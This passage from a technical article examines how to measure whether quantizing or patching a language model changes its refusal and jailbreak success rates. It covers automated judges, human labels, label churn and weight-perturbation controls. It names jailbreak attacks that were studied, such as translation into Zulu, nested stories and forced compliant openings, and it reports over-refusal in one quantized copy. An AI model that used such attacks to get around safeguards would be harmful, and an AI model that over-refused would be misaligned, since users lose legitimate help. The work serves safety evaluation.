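| Partial harmful answers | 10 | 40 | |
| ASR, complete answers only | 4% | 1% | −3 |
| ASR, complete or partial answers | 6% | 9% | +3 |

A patch that made harmful answers vaguer without making refusals more common could produce this pattern. The tester therefore needs to choose the definition before seeing the results, and preferably report both rates.

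In practice the definition and the judge's errors are hard to separate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the replies with three judges. One was a keyword list and one a trained classifier. The third was a Qwen3 model that followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring method that gives refusals zero and other replies

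score = (specificity rating + convincingness rating − 2) ÷ 8

Both ratings run from 1 to 5, and "specificity" means how detailed the answer is. A score above 0.5 counts as success, so a reply rated 3 on both scales fails and a reply rated 3 and 4 succeeds.

| Attack | Keyword list | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
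| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation is the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final replies from the Vicuna model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword list counted these as successful attacks because they contained no refusal phrase. A patched model that misunderstood more requests could look less safe for the same reason.

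Of the three judges, the classifier rated the story attack lowest and the Qwen3 judge rated translation lowest, so none was consistently the strictest. Some of the difference may arise because the judges did not always score the same replies. When an attack produced several replies, a separate model chose one for the classifier, while the other two judges considered them all. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that one cannot tell from disagreement alone which judge is wrong.

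Scoring several replies per request makes both real failures and false alarms more common. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies at random, a model that never gives a harmful answer could have an ASR of 39% with 49 replies per request. The effect is probably smaller in practice because a judge's errors tend to repeat on similar replies. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered each unchanged request 100 times. Its ASR was 100% when scored by keywords and 50% when scored by the Qwen3 judge.

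*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests which of six judges agree best with human labels on two sets of replies. One set has 400 replies, including refusals. The other, from Huang, Zhang and colleagues, has 330 replies without explicit refusals. People labeled 73 of those 330 as successful attacks.

JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers, did best on both sets, with 92.3% accuracy on the first and 95.2% on the second. It wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successful. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the second set. Its other scores imply that it flagged about 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly. Its ASR would be 26%, compared with 22% by human judgment.

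A judge's published accuracy may not hold in a new setup. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report 97.3% for JailMeter on their own 330 replies, but Mu found JADES the most accurate on the same replies with 95.2%, so JailMeter must have scored lower in Mu's test. Mu ran five of the six judges, including JailMeter, on the same underlying language model, which may explain the drop. Even an accurate judge could make different errors on an original model and its patched copy, which Mu did not test.

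### Correcting the gap with human labels

If a tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the first formula gives the true rate:

true ASR = (measured ASR + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Abbas and colleagues trace this correction to epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it for screening tests in 1978. In the invented example with two equally safe models, the correction changes both measured rates to the true 5% if the tester uses the judge's error rates for each model separately. If the tester uses the error rates for the original on both models, the false gap grows from −3.8 to −4.5 points.

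Abbas and colleagues used another method, which needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The corrected keyword list and Llama Guard sorted all the replies into four groups, according to whether each judge saw a refusal or harm. The human labels showed how often replies in each group were truly harmful, which gives

estimated ASR = sum over groups of (share of the model's replies in the group × share of the group that people call harmful)

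The group sizes came from each precision separately, but the human labels came from all precisions together. Pooling the labels assumes, for example, that a flagged 4-bit reply is as likely to be truly harmful as a flagged 16-bit reply. In the invented case this is false, because people would confirm as harmful 49% of the original's flagged replies and 83% of the patched model's. The next table applies each correction to that case, with two groups, flagged and unflagged.

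| Correction | Original | Patched model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.25% | 5.45% | −3.8 |
| Original's error rates for both models | 5.00% | 0.53% | −4.5 |
| Groups, human labels pooled | 6.15% | 3.85% | −2.3 |
| Groups, separate human labels for each model | 5.00% | 5.00% | 0 |

Pooling the labels from both models removes less than half of the false gap. To test whether a judge treats the models alike, people therefore have to label replies from each model and keep the two sets of labels separate.

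Abbas and colleagues calculated how much their result depends on pooling, which assumes that the share of truly harmful replies in each group is the same at both precisions. The 2.6-point rise in harmful answers would vanish if that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16 bits in every group, and would double if it were 2.6 points higher. The difference estimated from the 51 labeled replies at those two precisions is 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from −23.1 to 31.0, so the data are consistent with either. The narrow interval around the 2.6-point rise, from 1.7 to 3.5, is valid only if the pooling assumption is correct.

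Labeling each model's replies separately is practical for flagged replies. On 520 prompts, the judge in the invented case would flag about 48 of the original's replies and 28 of the patched model's, and people could read all 76. Unflagged replies are harder to check because there are so many and so few are harmful. If people read 100 of them from one model and found nothing harmful, up to 3% of the rest could still be harmful, enough to use up almost all of a 3-point margin. A second judge can pick out suspicious replies for people to read first, but people also need to read a random sample of the others. When a reply's outcome changes between precisions, Abbas and colleagues recommend labeling both versions.

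Human labels are also imperfect. The two annotators in this study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement, and had to settle their differences before the labels could be used. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues had a second person relabel 30 of their disputed replies, the kappa was 0.63. Before labeling starts, testers should write down how to treat partial answers, nonsense and soft refusals, because annotators who disagree about these could shift the ASR by more than the margin.

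## Telling a real change in refusal from noise

Even with a perfect judge, the patched model and the original would get different labels on some prompts. A new random seed, a restarted server or a tiny rounding error can change the first words of a reply, which may change the rest. A tester needs to know how often labels differ when nothing important has changed.

Kaya measured this for refusal in three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and their 8-bit and 4-bit copies. There were two main stress tests:

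- The forced-start test used 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The tokens came from a version of each original with its refusal removed, so all copies of a model continued the same opening.
- The free-start test used 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and let the model open the reply itself.

The software always picked the most likely token and stopped after 128 tokens. The equivalence margin was 5 points. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

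### How often labels change without a real effect

Kaya first generated 100 forced-start replies twice from the same 16-bit weights. The two sets were identical for both models checked this way, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, so differences between copies came from the weights, not the software.

| Forced-start test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies identical to the original's, 8-bit | 8% | 35% | 7% |
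| Churn, 8-bit | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Change in harmful replies, 8-bit (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Churn, 4-bit | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

Rounding to 8 bits rewrote most of the replies and changed up to a tenth of the labels, but the changes went both ways and nearly canceled. None of the three changes in rate was significant. The 8-bit copy can therefore serve as a control that shows how many label changes to expect from a modification that does little harm. A changed label on one prompt is not evidence of damage, and neither is a large number of changed labels by itself. The 4-bit Llama copy received a different label on 104 prompts, but 52 changed in each direction, so its overall rate stayed the same.

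With random sampling, a 4-bit copy can disagree with the original about as often as two runs of the original disagree with each other. When Kaya sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. But three runs of each model showed that Qwen's labels for individual prompts were less stable at 4 bits. The average variance of a prompt's label, which is 0 if the label never changes and 0.25 if both labels are equally likely, rose from 0.075 to 0.103.

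Other software may not give identical replies even at temperature 0. Larsen ran four larger models with five random seeds at that setting, where the seed should make no difference, but between 4.9% and 12.0% of the 876 prompts still received more than one label. Llama-3.1-8B gave identical replies all five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks batching is the likely cause. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label.

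Some of this variation came from the judge. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts. Larsen's rates also can't be compared directly with Kaya's churn, because labels are more likely to differ across five runs than across two, and Larsen used separate labels for refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Merging partial compliance with one of the other two labels reduced the share of unstable prompts across all settings from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which label it was merged with.

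A judge that samples its verdicts adds noise, which testers can easily avoid by setting its temperature to 0. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave ten harmful verdicts out of ten. The attack success rate (ASR) was 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. Part of this drop comes from the rule itself, since a reply that the judge flags 90% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts out of ten only 35% of the time. With the judge's temperature at 0, the drop disappeared. The exact figures are uncertain because Monteuuis and colleagues describe their test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. Still, there is little reason to run a judge at any other temperature, although a temperature of 0 only makes its verdicts repeatable and doesn't ensure that they are correct.

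The server and its software can also change results. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured these effects on two models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to identify which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. They used the same 2,400 decisions throughout.

| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Server restarted with identical settings | 0–0.92% |
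| Different software, batch size or calculation routine | 0.25–0.67% |
| Weights quantized to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 3.50–5.79% |

4-bit quantization clearly changed more decisions than any other source of change, but 8-bit quantization sometimes did not. One 8-bit copy changed 21 decisions, while restarting the server for a 4-bit copy of the same model changed 20. Churn was lower than in Kaya's tests, probably because these models make each decision in one step, whereas a chat model builds on its own earlier words. The percentages therefore don't apply to refusal, but refusal tests still need a control. A tester who runs the original in one program and the patched model in another measures the combined effect of the patch and the change of program.

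### Two changes in opposite directions

Kaya used the 8-bit copies as a baseline and found two clear effects of 4-bit rounding. The table shows the change in the share of requests that each 4-bit copy answered, according to the automated judge.

| Change from the original (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

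Qwen2.5-3B continued the supplied openings into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 95% interval for the increase is 2.8 to 9.8 percentage points. Labels changed for 101 prompts, from harmless to harmful for 68 and from harmful to harmless for 33.

Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate on the jailbreak prompts instead fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, and the interval for the drop runs from 6.2 to 14.0 points. The labels of 67 prompts changed, 54 of them from compliance to refusal. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The 8-bit copy's compliance rate on the same prompts fell by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

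Neither model changed significantly in its other test. Llama's result with a forced start was equivalent to the original's within 5 points. For Qwen with a free start, the interval runs from −6.5 to +2.0 points, so a drop of more than 5 points is still possible.

The two tests used different prompts and different openings. To separate their effects, Kaya gave the models the jailbreak prompts again and forced each reply to begin with "Sure, here is". Llama's change disappeared, so on these prompts it depended on the model generating its own opening. Qwen didn't become more compliant with the forced opening, which suggests its change requires a more strongly compliant opening, a certain kind of prompt, or both.

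The 4-bit Llama copy's lower compliance may not be an improvement, because the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Its refusal rate on these rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, an increase of 5.7 points (interval 1.4 to 10.0). Its refusals barely changed on XSTest's safe prompts, which lack that style. The copy seems to have become more likely to refuse requests with jailbreak-like wording, whether or not they are harmful. Kaya had not planned this comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests, so it needs repeating. On the same harmless requests, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell from 21.0% to 12.4%.

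### How large the changes are

The direction of Qwen's change is much more certain than its size. Kaya labeled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which copy wrote them. By these labels, harmful continuations rose by 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4), three times the judge's estimate.

The interval is wide because of how Kaya chose the replies. For Qwen, Kaya included all 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge labelled neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 stands for about 16 prompts, so a single pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The 101 pairs show a clear difference, with Kaya judging only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in nine, but they contribute just 4.4 points to the estimate. Most of the other 15 points must come from around five pairs in which the judge had labelled both replies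 harmless.

Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge probably comes from the 128-token limit on replies. The 4-bit Qwen copy reached that limit in 85% of its replies. Many opened with what sounded like a refusal, began to comply and then broke off. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the judge usually did so only when the harmful content itself appeared. Tripling the limit on 150 prompts raised the judge's estimate from 4.0 to 6.0 points, so the short replies did not create the effect. But Kaya was the only annotator and saw the two replies side by side, and the judge was also a 4-bit Qwen model. A second annotator and longer replies would give a better estimate of the effect's size.

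Choosing the most striking result from a first test also exaggerates its size. Before the free-start test, Kaya had tried the 4-bit copies on 200 other WildJailbreak prompts.

| Change from the original (points) | First 200 prompts | 400 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.0 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −14.5 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.0 | +3.8 |

All three changes were smaller on the new prompts, and one reversed. The first result for Qwen3-4B had a p-value of 0.0002, but the second was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Anyone who develops a patch and reports its results on the same prompts faces this problem too. Llama's change is convincing because Kaya predicted its direction and then confirmed it on prompts that weren't used to make the prediction.

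### The rounding error or any change of that size?

Quantizing a model to 4 bits slightly changes nearly every weight. Qwen may become more compliant after any change of that size, or the particular pattern of rounding errors may matter. Kaya tested this using copies with different errors of the same overall size.

The method begins by subtracting each original weight from its rounded value, which gives the rounding error. Adding this error back to the original weights, but storing the result at 16 bits, reproduces the 4-bit model. Other versions of the error then produce the controls:

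- The mirrored copy subtracts the error instead of adding it.
- A shuffled copy moves the errors to different weights within the same group of 64.
- A Gaussian copy replaces them with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled so that their overall size is the same.
- A scaled copy adds half or twice the error.

The table applies this to the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, which 4-bit rounding turns into 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.00. The shuffled and Gaussian errors are invented examples.

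| Copy | Change to each weight | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 0, +0.02, −0.01, −0.04 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0.00 |
| Mirrored | 0, −0.02, +0.01, +0.04 | 0.70, −0.34, 0.12, 0.08 |
| Shuffled | −0.04, 0, +0.02, −0.01 | 0.66, −0.32, 0.13, 0.03 |
| Gaussian | +0.030, −0.010, −0.030, +0.014 | 0.730, −0.330, 0.080, 0.054 |
| Half | 0, +0.01, −0.005, −0.02 | 0.70, −0.31, 0.105, 0.02 |

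If disturbing Qwen in any way made it more compliant, the mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian copies should also comply more often. If the specific pattern of the disturbance mattered, the changes in compliance for the shuffled and Gaussian copies should scatter around zero, and the mirrored copy should comply less often.

| Change from the original (points) | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
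|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, stored at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The results fit the second explanation. The random copies averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and the effect of the real error grew almost in proportion to its size. Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for the real error.

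Comparing the real and mirrored copies also shows how much of the change depends on the sign of the error. Half the difference between their changes in refusal is the part that reverses with the sign, which is 4.6 points for Qwen and −7.0 for Llama. The rest, half their sum, is 1.6 points for Qwen and −3.3 for Llama. Up to a third of Llama's change could therefore be a general response to disturbance. Llama's shuffled copies also suggest this, since their refusal changed by an average of −4.8 points.

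The experiment is weaker evidence that real rounding errors have unusually large effects. Llama's six random copies have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real error's change of −10.3 points is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen, the distance is nearly three standard deviations. Kaya's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between random errors, and six examples give only a rough idea of that variation. A random change to the weights can apparently move refusal by several points either way. One shuffled Llama copy complied 7.3 points less often than the original, and one Gaussian copy complied 6.5 points more often.

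This would explain why studies of quantization disagree, since each method produces different errors. A 4-bit copy made with AWQ reproduced Qwen's change (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). A Q4_K_M copy reproduced neither, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. The number of bits does not explain the difference for Qwen, because another format with the same 5 bits per weight raised Qwen's harmful continuations by 4.1 points. A result for one 4-bit file is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model.

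These experiments also show that a small test can easily mislead. On the first 150 prompts, the 16-bit copy containing Qwen's real error changed by 0.7 points and the actual 4-bit copy by 4.7, although their weights were practically the same. On all 562 prompts, the changes were 4.8 and 6.2 points.

### Why close decisions change

Labels change mostly where the original was nearly undecided. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, describe this in terms of the decision margin, which is unrelated to the equivalence margin. It is the log-probability of the option the original prefers minus that of the best alternative. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, gives their formula for the effect of quantization:

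new decision margin ≈ c × old decision margin + b

The factor c is usually below 1, so quantization usually shrinks the margin, and a negative result means the decision has changed. If c is 0.8 and b is −0.1, a margin of 2 becomes 1.5 and the decision stands, but a margin of 0.1 becomes −0.02 and the decision flips. A positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive, so shrinkage alone can't flip a decision without the offset b or some extra variation. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that the formula predicted the share of flipped decisions in 16 models with a median error of 1 percentage point.

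*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) proposes a different account for reward models, which score replies during RLHF. It treats quantization as random noise added to the decision margin. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a decision with a margin of 0.1 has a 42% chance of flipping, while one with a margin of 1 has a 2% chance. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips occurred at margins below two standard deviations. The account worked less well for language models acting as judges. For one copy of Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted share of flipped decisions was 23.6%, but the actual share was 37.6%.

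Both accounts imply that a tester can tell from the original model alone which replies are most likely to change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same pattern for biased replies, where uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Margins can also shrink without any label changing. *HiFA4* (2026) reports narrower margins after 4-bit quantization of a model's attention calculations, even on questions the model still answered correctly. A patched model could likewise refuse the same plain requests as the original but be easier to jailbreak.

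Neither shrinking margins nor random noise predicts whether a model will refuse more or less. In the free-start test, the original Llama complied with 180 prompts and refused 220. The 4-bit copy changed its decision on 30% of the prompts where the original complied but only 6% of those where it refused. Shrinking margins or random noise could produce this difference only if the original's decisions to comply had much smaller margins than its decisions to refuse. It seems more likely that this particular rounding error pushed the model toward refusal, which also fits the results for the mirrored and scaled copies.

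### Looking inside the model instead

Generating and judging thousands of replies is slow, so an internal measurement that could replace it would help. Likelihood is the easiest candidate to compute, but in Kaya's tests it did not even correctly rank the copies by how much their behavior changed. Of the three models, Llama lost the least likelihood at 4 bits, but its behavior changed the most. A copy of Qwen2.5-3B in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lost almost twice as much likelihood as the standard 4-bit copy, yet its forced-start rate fell by only 0.7 points.

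*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* found a similar failure from quantizing a model's KV cache rather than its weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

Measuring refusal more directly did not solve the problem. Kaya measured how far each copy's internal signals lay along the direction that mediates refusal, just before each reply began. If this measure predicted behavior, copies with lower values should have complied more often.

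The internal measure was 0.80 lower in the 4-bit Qwen copy than in the original, and slightly higher in its mirrored copy. However, it was also 0.66 lower in one Gaussian copy and 0.61 lower in the MXFP4 copy, and neither of these was significantly more compliant. In the free-start test, the measure fell further for the 4-bit copy, by 1.42, without a significant change in behavior. Across 15 copies of Qwen, the correlation between the measure and compliance was −0.44, which could be chance. For Llama it was −0.54 and barely significant, but in the copy with twice the error, which refused the most, the measure changed in the opposite direction to what this correlation predicts.

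In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure whether a model recognizes danger. At each layer, they estimate the 100 words the model is most ready to produce just before it replies, and count how many relate to refusal, risk or illegality. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless prompt that only sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 means the counts don't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The method needs neither a generated reply nor a judge. They applied it to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

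Prosvirnin and colleagues point out that a model can recognize that a request is dangerous and still comply. A score for how well the model recognizes danger therefore can't show that there is no gap in refusal between the patched model and the original, but it could help explain one. For example, it might show that the patched model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer refuses them.

### Comparing four copies

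The same design can test a patched model. The tester runs the original twice, and the 8-bit copy, the unpatched 4-bit copy and the patched 4-bit copy once each, all on the same prompts with the same software and judge. The next table shows invented results for 400 prompts. The original's ASR is 30%, and "worse" means that only the second model in the pair gave a harmful answer.

| Comparison | Worse | Better | Churn | Change in ASR (points) |
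|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and its second run | 9 | 7 | 4% | +0.5 |
| Original and 8-bit | 17 | 15 | 8% | +0.5 |
| Original and unpatched 4-bit | 50 | 22 | 18% | +7.0 |
| Unpatched and patched 4-bit | 18 | 42 | 15% | −6.0 |
| Original and patched 4-bit | 42 | 38 | 20% | +1.0 |

The second run and the 8-bit copy show how many labels can change without real damage. Rounding to 4 bits clearly makes the model less safe, and the patch removes most of the increase in attack success rate (ASR). The patched model's ASR is nearly the same as the original's, but many of its failures are on different prompts. Its labels still differ from the original's on 20% of prompts, far more than the 8-bit copy's do. Quantization had changed the labels on 72 prompts, and the patch restored only 26 of them while changing the labels on 34 other prompts.

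Even the equal ASR is uncertain here. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −2.7 to +4.7 points, so the test can't establish equivalence within 3 points. Establishing that would take about 1,900 prompts, assuming 20% churn and a true gap of zero. Repeating the test at temperature 0 does not help, because repeated runs without randomness check the software but add no independent evidence (Hu, 2026, *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*).

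Hu's results also show why a tester should try more than one set of instructions. The study measured how well models recovered when a software tool temporarily failed. Under one set of instructions, 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B's recovery rate was 50 points lower than the 4-bit copy's, and under another it was 35 points higher. Each comparison used only ten tasks, and recovery from errors is not refusal, but a refusal gap measured with a single system prompt could also depend on that prompt.

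The 8-bit copy can also reveal a faulty setup. If its ASR differs from the original's by many points, as it did for plain AWQ in the Q-resafe tests, the tester should check the software and prompt format before blaming 4-bit rounding. But 8-bit rounding may itself change the model's refusals, so the second run of the original is still useful.

To find out why a patch works, a tester can also build matched controls by shuffling the patch's correction (the difference between the patched and unpatched weights) within each group and adding the result to the unpatched weights. Each control changes the weights by the same amount as the patch but lacks the learned pattern. If several controls lowered ASR as much as the patch did, the training would have contributed little beyond a disturbance that happened to help.

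Kaya did not test any patched models. Among the studies of repair methods, Al Hakim and colleagues come closest to the four-copy comparison. They report ASRs on HEx-PHI for originals, 8-bit copies, plain 4-bit copies and copies with protected weights. Those figures show how ASR changes, but measuring churn would require the labels for each prompt. The comparison would also have to be repeated for every new version of a patch, because re-rounding the patched weights creates new errors.
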